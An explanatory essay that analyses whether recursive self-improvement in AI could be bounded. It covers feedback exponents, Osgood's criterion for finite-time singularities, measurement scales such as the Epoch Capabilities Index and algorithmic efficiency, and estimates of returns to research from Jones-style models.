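# Measurable feedback variables that could bound recursive self-improvement in AI

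## What would it mean to bound recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems contribute to research that makes later AI systems more capable. The later systems may do more of the research, or do it better, so the gains can build on one another. How far and how fast this could go is disputed, and part of the dispute is about measurement. Researchers would like to find a feedback variable, a measurable quantity that expresses how strongly or how quickly a gain in capability leads to further gains. They could use it to tell whether the process stays within limits, or perhaps to keep it there.

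The statistician I. J. Good described the idea of recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

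*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosopher's analysis of Good's argument, rebuilds it as a chain of premises. In this version, a machine that is more intelligent than its designer by some fixed step can design another that is better by at least the same step, and enough such steps lead to intelligence far beyond the human level. Good's reasoning supports the claim that a better machine can design a better one, but not that each improvement is as large as the last. Chalmers calls the missing assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In his example of how it could fail, a 10 per cent gain in one generation yields only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine in that series designs a better one, but the combined gain never exceeds about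 21 per cent.

The argument also leaves out speed. Suppose each generation is 10 per cent better than the last but takes twice as long to build, and the first takes one year. Ten generations would then multiply capability by about 2.6 and take 1,023 years.

Chalmers finds proportionality plausible because fairly small differences in design ability among humans, such as between Alan Turing and an average person, seem to produce very large differences in what they design. He still ranks diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues from growth economics that the explosion Good thought would "unquestionably" follow may not happen if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input holds up the loop.

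Recursive self-improvement can still happen in a modest form. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the term whether humans do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and whether the gains explode or quickly fizzle out. This usage is better for a question about limits, because a definition that required an explosion would settle that question before anyone had measured anything. It is also very broad. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers in which AI systems revise their own outputs, train on data they generated, adapt the software around them or conduct AI research.

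Some writers reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for full automation. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), use it to mean a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Researchers at the AI evaluation organisation METR point out that others apply the term only where the feedback is strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

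### Feedback and its measures

Feedback occurs when a system's output returns as its input. Ord's example is a microphone near a loudspeaker. Sound from the speaker reaches the microphone, comes out of the speaker louder, and reaches the microphone again. With 30 metres between the two, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. If the amplifier is turned down far enough, each echo is fainter than the one before and the sound dies away, even though the loop remains. The effect of feedback therefore depends on its strength and on how long each loop takes.

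Economists express the strength of an effect as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another, with other inputs fixed. If a 1 per cent gain in the efficiency of AI software raises the rate of further improvement by 0.5 per cent, with the same researchers and chips, the elasticity is 0.5. At that elasticity, software has to become four times as efficient before the rate of improvement doubles.

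Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) required to reach a fixed level of capability. If half the compute suffices, A has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues use the performance of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text as the fixed level. Better algorithms cut the training compute required to match it by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose from 1 to 700 by this measure.

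Capability itself is harder to measure. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one figure per model, and models earn higher figures by doing well on the harder tests. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, in its medium setting, at 150. Only differences between values are meaningful, and in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. For example, in Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano had an ECI of about 139 and solved 8 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while GPT-5 mini, about three points higher, solved 19 per cent.

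METR's time horizon measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled human two hours. At a stricter success rate, such as 80 per cent, the same model has a shorter horizon. Cunningham and colleagues treat the ECI and the time horizon as the two common measures of capability and warn that both have flaws.

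### One equation, three kinds of growth

A simple way to model the loop is to make the rate of improvement depend on the level already reached:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, k sets the pace, and p is the feedback exponent. The exponent is an elasticity, so when A rises by 1 per cent, the speed of improvement rises by p per cent. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(p−1), which is the speed of improvement relative to the level of A. As A rises, the growth rate falls if p−1 is negative, stays constant if it is zero, and rises if it is positive. Below, A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

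| p | Growth rate as A rises | A after 1 year | A after 1.9 years | A after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls | 2.25 | 3.8 | 36 |
| 1 | stays constant | 2.7 | 6.7 | about 22,000 |
| 1.5 | rises | 4 | 400 | no value: infinite at 2 years |

When p is 0.5, doubling A speeds up improvement by only 41 per cent, and the growth rate falls from 100 per cent a year at the start to about 17 per cent by year ten. When p is 1, growth is exponential. When p is above 1, the model has a finite-time singularity, which means that A passes every finite level before a definite date. Changing k moves that date but doesn't change the kind of growth. Cutting k to a tenth, for example, moves the date from two years to twenty.

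The three curves are close together after one year, at 2.25, 2.7 and 4. With noisy data and an uncertain k, an observer during that year would struggle to tell which curve they were on.

The equation holds outside inputs such as human researchers and compute fixed, so it describes only what the loop can do unaided. Cunningham and colleagues call the case with p above 1 self-sustaining acceleration. The equation also treats p as constant, though they think it probably varies. A process can accelerate for a while, then slow down when something weakens the feedback. They call this a growth spurt.

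### Four senses of "bounded"

Cunningham and colleagues describe growth with p below 1 as "fizzling out". This is a fair description of the growth rate but misleading about A, which keeps rising without limit. In the example above, A reaches 36 after ten years and about 2,600 after a hundred. Whether this process is bounded depends on what "bounded" means, and the word can mean at least four things.

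Bounding recursive self-improvement can mean that capability, A, has a ceiling it never passes. Ord illustrates this with logistic growth, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, in which the second term is negligible at first but later stops growth at K. Such a ceiling can go unnoticed for a long time. With K at one million and the same starting values as before, A is about 21,600 after ten years, only 2 per cent below the pure exponential. After twenty years it is about 998,000 and has almost stopped growing.

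"Bounded" can also mean that the relative growth rate has a cap. Exponential growth meets this condition because its relative rate never exceeds k, yet it has no ceiling. A stricter condition is that the relative growth rate eventually falls. Growth with p = 0.5 meets this condition and also has no ceiling.

In the weakest sense, recursive self-improvement is bounded if it has no finite-time singularity, meaning that it does not reach infinity by some date. Growth can be faster than exponential and still meet this condition, as Ord shows with dA/dt = A log(A), where A grows as a double exponential. If A starts at 2 and time is measured in years, A reaches 168 after two years, about 1.1 million after three, and a 45-digit number after five. A is finite on every date, though its growth rate rises forever. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in a passage that Cunningham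 reproduces, call this pattern a "Type I" growth explosion and use "Type II" for infinite output in finite time.

| Process | Ceiling on capability | Cap on growth rate | Growth rate eventually falls | No singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic growth | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| p = 0.5 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| p = 1 | no | yes | no | yes |
| dA/dt = A log(A) | no | no | no | yes |
| p = 1.5 | no | no | no | no |

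For smooth growth, the stronger senses imply the weaker ones, but not the reverse. A process that levels off under a ceiling must eventually slow, and a process with a highest growth rate cannot reach infinity by a fixed date. Even a process bounded in all four senses can grow very fast before it stops. For example, suppose growth follows p = 1.5 until A hits a hard ceiling at one million. The growth rate climbs from 100 per cent to 100,000 per cent a year, and A rises from one hundred to one million in about the last ten weeks.

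That case is close to what many of the modellers have in mind. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become literally infinite. The usual view is that the model will stop matching reality before the singularity, though it may fit well over many orders of magnitude until then. Chalmers accepts that physics imposes limits, but adds that human thought is probably nowhere near them. It is therefore easy to rule out a real singularity and accept that a ceiling exists, but this is not very informative without an estimate of how high the ceiling is.

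Most of the worries Ord lists are about pace. Capabilities could advance faster than safety research and society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between releases would leave no chance to learn from the ill effects of intermediate systems, and a developer a few months ahead of a rival would have a larger lead. The relevant bound for these worries is a cap on the growth rate that is low enough to be useful.

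There is a further complication, which is that the answer can depend on the scale. Chalmers concedes that if Good's argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled one, such as a logarithm. The ECI shows how. Imagine that the best score rises by 12 points every year, from 150 to 162 to 174. As a percentage of the score, growth is falling: 8 per cent in the first year and 7.4 per cent in the next. But Cunningham and colleagues, when they need a capability variable for their equations, use e raised to the power of the ECI, and on that scale the same history is steady exponential growth. One record, then, has a falling growth rate on one scale and a constant one on the other. (The strength of the feedback loop they calculate does not depend on this choice.)

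Algorithmic efficiency avoids the problem because it has a natural unit. Doubling A halves the compute needed for the same result, however intelligence is defined. But A does not directly measure what people care about. Cunningham and colleagues note that A could accelerate while capability does not, for instance if models were approaching a hard limit on what they can do. Or AI systems might become extremely good at optimising algorithms without improving much at the wider range of work that matters to the economy. We could then infer little about A from a limit on capability, or about the economy from runaway growth in A.

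### Describing a limit and imposing one

A variable can describe an existing limit or be used to impose a new one. The exponent p does the former. Researchers infer it from the record of past progress, and if it stays below 1 while outside inputs are fixed, the growth rate falls without anyone intervening. As examples of imposed limits, Ord mentions caps on how much capability can increase per month and enforced pauses when systems reach certain levels.

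These jobs require different properties. A descriptive variable must be predictive, but people need not be able to alter it. A variable used to impose a limit must be measurable in time to act, and people must also have a way to intervene in the loop. The ECI could serve as a trigger, for example under a rule that no developer may gain more than one point a month, but somebody would still have to stop a training run or withhold chips. Compute could do both jobs, since its supply may limit progress regardless of anyone's intentions and an authority could also ration it.

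Chalmers makes much the same distinction among the things that might prevent an intelligence explosion. Diminishing returns and upper limits on intelligence are structural obstacles, which apply regardless of what people want. Disinclination and active prevention are what he calls motivational defeaters. He thinks these are the most likely to stop an explosion, but finds it far from obvious that they will arise, or that legal, financial or even military prevention could succeed indefinitely.

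## Is growth unbounded if no limiting variable is known?

Growth is not necessarily unbounded, because "no limiting variable" can mean three things. The equation may have no damping term, which would weaken improvement as capability rises. Damping may exist in reality but be unmeasured. Or reality may have no damping at all. Only the first case has a definite consequence, and it applies only to the equation, where capability (A) rises without limit. If damping exists but nobody has measured it, we don't know when growth will slow. Measurement could hardly establish that the world has no damping, since damping that acts only at high capability may be undetectable at low capability.

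Unbounded growth in a model can also be very slow. A more general form of the equation is dA/dt = f(A), where f gives the speed of improvement at each level of A. If f is continuous and positive at every level, A eventually passes every level, because it could settle only where its speed fell to zero. This holds for the power law kA^p whatever the value of p. With p = −1, for example, each doubling of A halves the speed of improvement. If A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, A reaches only about 14 after a century, but it still grows without limit. Ord notes that the lack of a ceiling is a byproduct of the power law, in which diminishing returns can slow growth but never stop it. A modeller who starts from a power law has therefore already assumed that there is no ceiling.

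Unmeasured damping can go undetected for most of a process, as in the earlier logistic curve with a ceiling of one million. Researchers who can measure growth rates to within 5 per cent would not detect it until A reached 50,000. Three years later, A would be at half its ceiling and the growth rate would have halved.

An unknown variable could also accelerate growth. *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida, 2026) studies a quantity u whose rate of change depends on a "memory" v, which builds up from past values of u and gradually fades. In one case, that rate is v^p, with p above 1. If the strength of the memory shrinks to zero, u stays constant, but with any positive strength, u reaches infinity in finite time. An analyst who left the memory out of the model would predict no growth, which is a dangerous underestimate.

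### Osgood's criterion

For an undamped equation, a single calculation shows whether growth has a finite-time singularity. At level A, improvement proceeds at speed f(A), so a small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A), just as the time for a short stretch of road is its length divided by the speed. Adding up all the steps from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If f is positive at every level from A₀ upwards and this total is finite, A passes every finite level before the date t*. If the total is infinite, A is finite on every date. León, Peralta and Villa-Morales (2014), in *An Osgood's criterion for a semilinear stochastic differential equation*, trace the result to W. F. Osgood in 1898. The positivity condition matters because A stops growing at any level where f is zero, however steeply f rises above that level.

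For f = kA^p, the integral is A₀^(1−p)/(k(p−1)) when p is above 1, and infinite otherwise. With p = 1.5, A starting at 1 and k at 1 per year, the first doubling takes about seven months and each later one takes 71 per cent as long as the one before. These times form a geometric series, so infinitely many doublings take two years in total. With p = 1, every doubling takes 0.69 years, so the total is infinite.

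Doubling times that shrink towards zero produce a singularity only if they shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. If f = A log A, with natural logarithms, the solution is the double exponential A = A₀^(e^t), and the sum is infinite. When A starts at 2, the nth doubling takes log((n+1)/n) years, which is close to 1/n, and the first n doublings together take log(n+1) years. A hundred doublings take 4.6 years and a million take 13.8. A therefore stays finite at every date, even though its doubling time goes to zero.

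The table compares five functions, all with A starting at 2.

| f(A) | 1st doubling | 10th doubling | 100th doubling | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √A | 1.2 years | 26.5 years | about 930 trillion years | infinite |
| A | 253 days | 253 days | 253 days | infinite |
| A log A | 253 days | 35 days | 3.6 days | infinite |
| A (log A)² | 263 days | 4.8 days | 75 minutes | 1.44 years |
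| A^1.5 | 151 days | 6.7 days | 16 billionths of a second | 1.41 years |

Changing the growth rate f(A) from A log A to A (log A)² is enough to create a singularity. *Numerical integration of blow-up problems on the basis of non-local transformations* (2017) gives two quicker tests, but neither detects the difference. For smoothly rising f, a singularity requires f(A)/A to grow without limit, and one is guaranteed if f grows at least as fast as A^(1+κ) for some κ > 0. Both growth rates pass the first test and fail the second, so only the integral can distinguish them.

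Faster-than-exponential growth always has a singularity within the family of power laws, but not in general. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, allows an explosion to be defined as either sustained acceleration or a singularity, since the same condition produces both in that model. Cunningham and colleagues define the two separately, reserving "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Separate definitions are safer because if A grows at a rate of A log A, it keeps accelerating forever but never reaches infinity in finite time.

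*From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes a related mistake when it restricts true singularities to hyperbolic growth, the kind that a power law with p above 1 produces. Ord shows that growth also reaches infinity in finite time when f = A (log A)², where it eventually outruns any hyperbola, and when f = e^A, where it lags behind every hyperbola until the last moment.

Ord suggests how A log A growth could arise. Let A be the number of AI researchers, and suppose each becomes more productive in proportion to the logarithm of their total number, because they learn a little from one another's work. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had already argued for the same form in 2003, partly because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. But the zone between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and a small drag pushes a process out of it. If we multiply A log A by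 A^(−0.05), the growth rate rises until A is about 500 million and falls from then on. Ord concedes this, and he would treat the zone as little more than a footnote if development were continuous, but it proceeds in discrete cycles, which widens the zone a great deal.

### Close to the threshold

If A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, the singularity comes after 1/(p−1) years. That is two years for p = 1.5, ten for p = 1.1, a hundred for p = 1.01, and never for p = 1. Each doubling takes 29 per cent less time than the last when p is 1.5, 7 per cent less when it is 1.1, and 0.7 per cent less when it is 1.01. Researchers would have to detect that 0.7 per cent difference in a noisy record to tell p = 1.01 from exponential growth.

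Suppose the estimate of p is 1.05, give or take 0.06. If p is 1.11, the top of that range, A reaches infinity after about nine years. If p is 0.99, the bottom of the range, A is about 6,000 at that point and its growth rate has fallen from 100 to 92 per cent a year. The estimate would be remarkably precise by the standards of economics, but it would not settle whether a singularity occurs.

For the near future, though, it may hardly matter whether p is just above or just below one. After ten years, A is about 14,000 with p = 0.99 and 38,000 with p = 1.01. Raising k by a tenth has a larger effect, increasing A from 22,000 to 60,000 when p = 1. Someone planning for the next decade would therefore gain more from measuring the current pace accurately than from determining which side of one p is on.

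### Why a finite record cannot settle it

Ord's negative result is that, without strong assumptions about the form of f, no measurement over a finite range of A, however precise, can confirm or rule out a singularity. Climbing from the starting level to the highest level observed takes a finite time whatever the form of f, so whether the total time is finite depends entirely on the part of the integral above that level, where there are no measurements.

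Extrapolation can fail badly. Suppose A starts at 1 and f = A^1.5 up to A = 100. Every measurement in this range gives an exponent of exactly 1.5, so an observer would predict a singularity at two years. A reaches 100 after 1.8 years, when it is growing at 1,000 per cent a year. Now suppose that above 100, f = 15.85 × A^0.9, with the constant chosen so that f doesn't jump at A = 100. Then A = 100 × (t − 0.8)^10 from that point on, and at two years A is 619 instead of infinite. The growth rate falls from its peak and returns to its initial 100 per cent a year by year 10.8.

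It is just as possible to mistake a temporary slowdown for the end of rapid growth. Suppose f, the rate at which A increases, equals A^0.9 as A rises from 1 to 100. The growth rate then falls from 100 to 63 per cent a year over 5.8 years. If f is proportional to A^1.5 from that point on, with no sudden jump, A becomes infinite 3.2 years later.

These kinks are artificial, but the same thing can happen smoothly. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models research within a paradigm as having an effective limit X, so that research productivity is (1 − x/X)^β at capability x. Further progress gets harder at a rate of β/(X − x), which climbs steeply near the limit. Gains amplify as long as the recursive gain, g, exceeds this rate. If X is 100, β is 2 and g stays at 0.1, the ratio of gain to hardening is 5 at the start, 4 when x is 20, and 1 when x is 80. A measurement at 20 would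 correctly show strong amplification but would not reveal that it stops at 80. A scientific advance could then raise X and restart the process.

Ord would still take an elasticity above 1 over some range as limited evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as limited evidence against. He would also look at how the elasticity has been changing. I think the result matters less for predicting pace than for predicting singularities. In the example with the kink, the observer wrongly predicted a singularity but was right about everything up to A = 100, including a tenfold rise in the growth rate. Ruling out the singularity would have given little comfort, because A still reaches a trillion within eleven years.

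### What would certify a bound

Ruling out a singularity requires an upper limit on f that holds at every level A could still reach, but it doesn't require knowing f itself. León and colleagues prove the comparison result behind this. If a process never improves faster than b(A), where b is a non-decreasing function, it stays at or below the solution of dA/dt = b(A) from the same starting point. When the integral of 1/b is infinite, that solution is finite on every date, so the process is too.

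How much such a limit guarantees depends on its shape. In the table, c is any fixed positive number.

| What holds at every future level | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| f(A) is at most cA log A | no singularity |
| f(A) is at most cA | a growth rate that never exceeds c |
| f(A) is at most cA^0.9 | a growth rate that eventually falls towards zero |
| f reaches zero at some level | a ceiling at that level |

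The size of c also matters. If c is 50 per year, the limit cA rules out a singularity but still allows A to grow by a factor of more than a billion trillion in one year.

A record of past progress can't establish a limit of this kind, for the reason Ord gives. The limit must be justified by something that also holds at levels nobody has seen, such as a physical law, a supply that cannot grow, or an enforced rule.

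In AI research, compute, data and money change along with A, but Osgood's criterion covers only a single variable. For several variables no general test exists, even when the equations are known. *A simple geometric construction of an ODE with undecidable blow-ups* (2024) describes a smooth system of equations that simulates a universal computer. Its solution reaches infinity in finite time exactly when the simulated program halts, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts. This system was built to be undecidable, so it gives no reason to think that ordinary growth models are. But if dA/dt is at most cA whatever the other variables do, we can rule out A reaching infinity in finite time without solving for them.

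### Which scale?

As with the ECI, taking logarithms turns exponential growth into a straight line. If A grows double-exponentially, at the rate A log A, then its logarithm, B, grows exponentially.

A singularity also survives taking the logarithm. If A passes every finite level by some date, so does B = ln A. With f = A^1.5, B obeys dB/dt = e^(B/2) and still reaches infinity at two years. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does. Similar measures always agree on whether a singularity occurs, but they may give different exponents. For this process, the exponent measured on A is always 1.5. The exponent measured on B is B/2, which is below 1 until A reaches about 7.4 and then keeps rising without limit. Early on, two teams tracking the same process could therefore report exponents on opposite sides of 1 if one used A and the other used B.

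Chess ratings show that neither scale has to be the true one. An Elo rating is the logarithm of an underlying strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. On the usual scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A program that gains 100 points every year is therefore improving linearly in Elo and exponentially in strength. Ord complains that papers describe progress in chess as merely linear, in contrast with other fields, when the linearity comes from the choice of units.

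Some measures aren't similar in Ord's sense, and for these even a singularity can be an artefact. One example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to measure how long a system runs on average before it fails. Suppose an AI system fails at 10 per cent of its tasks and this figure drops by one percentage point a year. It fails once per 10 tasks at the start, once per 20 after five years, once per 100 after nine, and never after ten. The number of tasks per failure, M, obeys dM/dt = 0.01M² exactly, so a researcher would measure an exponent of 2 and correctly predict that M will be infinite in year ten, but only because the system stops making mistakes on those tasks.

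Ord uses the physics term "coordinate singularity" for an infinity that disappears when we measure the same thing differently. He places METR's time horizon close to this category. The horizon would become infinite if a model were perfectly reliable at the benchmark's kind of computer task at every length. That model might still be poor at learning on the job or at original thinking, and another model might solve harder tasks with far less compute. An accelerating time horizon is weak evidence of an intelligence explosion, because it could mean that models are close to mastering a narrow set of tasks.

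Gains in algorithmic efficiency may also fail to improve capability. Ord points out that even unlimited effective compute might not help in fields where answers can't be scored automatically, since much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable solutions. Conversely, a percentage score could not show a singularity in the capability it measures, because it cannot exceed 100.

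### A proposed test on real data

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, try to turn this mathematics into a test that companies and regulators could run. They track a capability index I, built from benchmark losses, and estimate the slope d log(dI/dt)/d log I over a moving window. For a power law, this slope is the feedback exponent p. They count a slope significantly above 1 as evidence for a singular regime, provided limits on power and bandwidth aren't binding. If the slope is not significantly above 1 and a suitable upper limit on dI/dt also holds, they regard the absence of a singularity as certified.

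Jafari and colleagues' results on upper limits are sound and follow from Osgood's criterion. However, they also claim that the slope stays the same if one replaces I with aI + b, with a positive. Multiplying by a doesn't change the slope, but adding b does. Let dI/dt = I, which is exponential growth with a slope of 1, and define J = I + b. Then dJ/dt = J − b, and the slope on the new scale is J/(J − b). With b = 9 and I = 1, the slope is 10. With a negative b, it is below 1. The slope approaches 1 as J grows, so the shift can't change the eventual verdict, but the test uses the slope measured today.

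They make this worse by setting I to zero at a reference date, where its logarithm is undefined. Suppose some underlying quantity X equals 1 on that date and obeys dX/dt = X^1.5, so that it reaches a singularity in two years. Measured as I = X − 1, the slope is 1.5 × I/(I + 1), which stays below 1 until X has tripled. The test would therefore not detect the coming singularity for the first ten months.

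The index also has an upper limit. Jafari and colleagues compute the index from the logarithm of each benchmark loss relative to an irreducible minimum. If losses can't fall below their minima, it can't exceed a fixed value, however capable AI systems become. For example, if every loss starts at twice its minimum, that value is log 2, or about 0.69. If the assumed minima are wrong and losses can fall to zero, an infinite index would mean perfect scores on the benchmarks, much as an infinite time between failures does.

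Their bound on the date of the singularity also contains a mistake. The theorem assumes that dI/dt is at least a₀I^p above some threshold I₁, with p greater than 1. For a process that starts below the threshold, they bound the remaining time by (I₁^(1−p) − I(0)^(1−p))/(a₀(p−1)). With p = 2, a₀ = 1, I(0) = 1 and I₁ = 2, this gives minus half a year. The assumption also doesn't guarantee that the process reaches the threshold. Ichida's version of such a theorem handles this properly by requiring growth to be positive below the threshold and adding the time needed to reach it.

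The decision rule also has a statistical weakness, because failing to find a slope above 1 doesn't show that the slope is 1 or less. A company would therefore find it easier to pass if it measured its progress less carefully. Suppose researchers have 24 monthly readings, the logarithm of speed has a random error of 0.3, and the logarithm of capability has a standard deviation of 1. If the true exponent is 1.1, a test at the usual 5 per cent level misses it about half the time. Their sample-size formula requires 56 readings to catch it four times out of five. For an exponent of 1.01, it requires about 5,600, or more than 460 years of monthly data.

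Jafari and colleagues also require the upper limit on dI/dt. If that limit held at every future level of capability, it would rule out a singularity by itself, and the slope test would be unnecessary. But they write the limit as the product of two factors, the service that power and bandwidth allow and Φ(I), which describes how capability affects the speed of improvement. A company can meter its power supply, but Φ has to satisfy Osgood's criterion all the way to infinity, and they propose to estimate it by regression on past data. That again uses a finite record to predict behavior beyond it.

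The slope is more informative for a quantity with a natural zero. The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't have one, since only differences between its values are meaningful. If the index rose at 10 points a year at 140 and 12 points a year at 150, the slope would be about 2.6. Had Epoch AI set the scale 100 points lower, the same results would give a slope of about 0.8. Algorithmic efficiency avoids this problem, because an A of zero would mean that no amount of compute suffices, and changing its units only multiplies it by a constant.

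## Do diminishing returns to research keep the loop in check?

Research tends to get harder as a field advances, because people find the easy improvements first. If this outweighs the extra research that better AI systems can do, the feedback exponent p is below 1 and growth slows. The economist Charles Jones published a model in 1995 that allows the two effects to be compared. Applied to AI software, his equation is

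dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the number of researchers, and δ reflects how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. Doubling a team usually yields less than twice the output, because people duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which Ord calls the "fishing-out effect". Dividing the equation by A gives a growth rate of δL^λA^(−β), so with a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β.

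Suppose β is 1 and a fixed team doubles A in its first year. A then rises by the same amount every year, reaching 11 after ten years and 101 after a hundred. Over that century, the growth rate falls from 100 per cent a year to 1 per cent. This is the power law from the previous sections with p = 1 − β, so for any positive β the growth rate falls but A has no ceiling. Jones explained the exponential growth of technology by adding a growing population, which supplies more and more researchers.

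For A to grow at a steady rate, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. Each doubling of research effort then produces λ/β doublings of A, a ratio called the returns to research, r. If r is 0.5, research effort has to quadruple every time A doubles.

### When AI does the research

The number of human researchers doesn't depend on A, but the number of AI researchers does, since more efficient software lets the same chips run more copies. Ord therefore replaces L with C × A, where C is the compute available for research. The equation becomes

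dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, p = 1 + λ − β. Doubling A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because the workforce doubles, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates exactly when λ is larger than β, which is when r is above 1.

For example, suppose λ is 0.7 and the first doubling of A takes six months. If β is 1, then r and p are both 0.7, and each doubling takes 23 per cent longer than the one before. The first ten doublings take 15 years and the eleventh takes four. If β is 0.5 instead, r is 1.4, p is 1.2, and each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. The first ten doublings take 2.9 years, the eleventh takes about six and a half weeks, and A becomes infinite after 3.9 years.

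How fast growth accelerates depends on λ as well as r, because the exponent is p = 1 + λ(1 − 1/r). If r stays at 1.4 but λ is 0.2, p is only 1.06 and the singularity comes after 13 years instead of 3.9.

The substitution L = C × A also assumes that software improvements reduce the compute needed to train AI and the compute needed to run it by the same factor. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, expect the two to fall at roughly similar rates. If they don't, the value r must exceed for growth to accelerate changes. For example, it would be 2 if the number of AI researchers rose only with the square root of A.

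However, the model lets AI labour become more plentiful but not more intelligent. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also use some of their research to make their successors smarter.

### Estimating r from growth rates

In Jones's equation, the growth rate of A itself changes at a proportional rate of λg_L − βg_A, where g_L and g_A are the growth rates of research effort and efficiency. When g_A is steady, this expression is zero, which gives

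r = λ/β = g_A/g_L

If efficiency doubles every 8 months and the number of researchers doubles every 12, r is 1.5.

The ratio is a biased estimate of r when growth is not steady. It overestimates r if progress is slowing down and underestimates r if progress is speeding up, as it would be in a loop that had just begun to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues accept the ratio for past AI research because algorithmic progress has been fairly smooth, but they don't expect it to hold if recursive self-improvement changes the pace.

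Using the ratio of growth rates to estimate r can produce a large error. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied the chess program Stockfish, whose developers have updated it frequently since 2013. They converted its gains in Elo rating into gains in efficiency, counting about 99 points as one doubling, and measured research effort by the number of tests per day on the project's testing platform. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, a ratio of about 2.4. They then fitted a version of Jones's equation that allows for random variation and sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish adopted a neural network to evaluate positions. This gave an r of 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15.

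At that value of r, testing that grows by 23 per cent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent a year. Stockfish was therefore improving much faster than its inputs could support in the long run, and the simple ratio overstated the returns to research because it was based on this temporary pace.

Erdil and colleagues had 255 observations of Stockfish's efficiency, but only one overall rate of improvement for each of four other software fields. For each of those four, they started with a very wide range of possible values for r, centred on 1, and updated that range using the single rate. They measured research effort by the number of different authors publishing papers in the field.

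| Field and period | Median or best estimate of r | 90 per cent interval | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 2013–2024 | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training), 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems), 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
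| Linear programming (a type of optimisation), 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

The Stockfish interval is a rough conversion of the standard error. According to the analysis, the probability that r is above 1 is more than three in four for computer vision and reinforcement learning, but only slightly more than one in two for linear programming.

SAT solvers are the only field whose whole interval lies above 1, but the data behind that result are weak. Erdil and colleagues assumed that the algorithms doubled in efficiency every two years. They based this on the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and a statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. The interval doesn't account for possible error in this assumption.

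Who counts as a researcher matters just as much. The ratio of 1.45 for computer vision implies that the number of authors grew by almost 90 per cent a year, which is possible because deep learning for vision was a young field with few authors at the start. If a broader count of researchers had grown half as fast in logarithmic terms, or about 37 per cent a year, the ratio would have been 2.9. Erdil and colleagues had too little data to tell which count was better.

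Effort can also respond to progress, as when people join a field because it looks promising. This reverse causation could bias estimates of r in either direction. For Stockfish, there is statistical evidence that testing affects progress. But in the US productivity data assembled by Bloom and colleagues, Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that measured research effort had no effect.

Estimating λ and β separately is harder still. When research effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, many combinations of the exponents fit equally well as long as their ratio is the same. The two series in the US data are so closely correlated that 67 yearly observations provide only about as much information for this purpose as three would. For software, the median estimates of λ in all four fields with sparse data are above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles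 the speed of progress. That contradicts the usual assumption about duplicated work, though the intervals are wide and include values well below 1. These data therefore give some indication of whether growth would accelerate, but very little indication of how fast.

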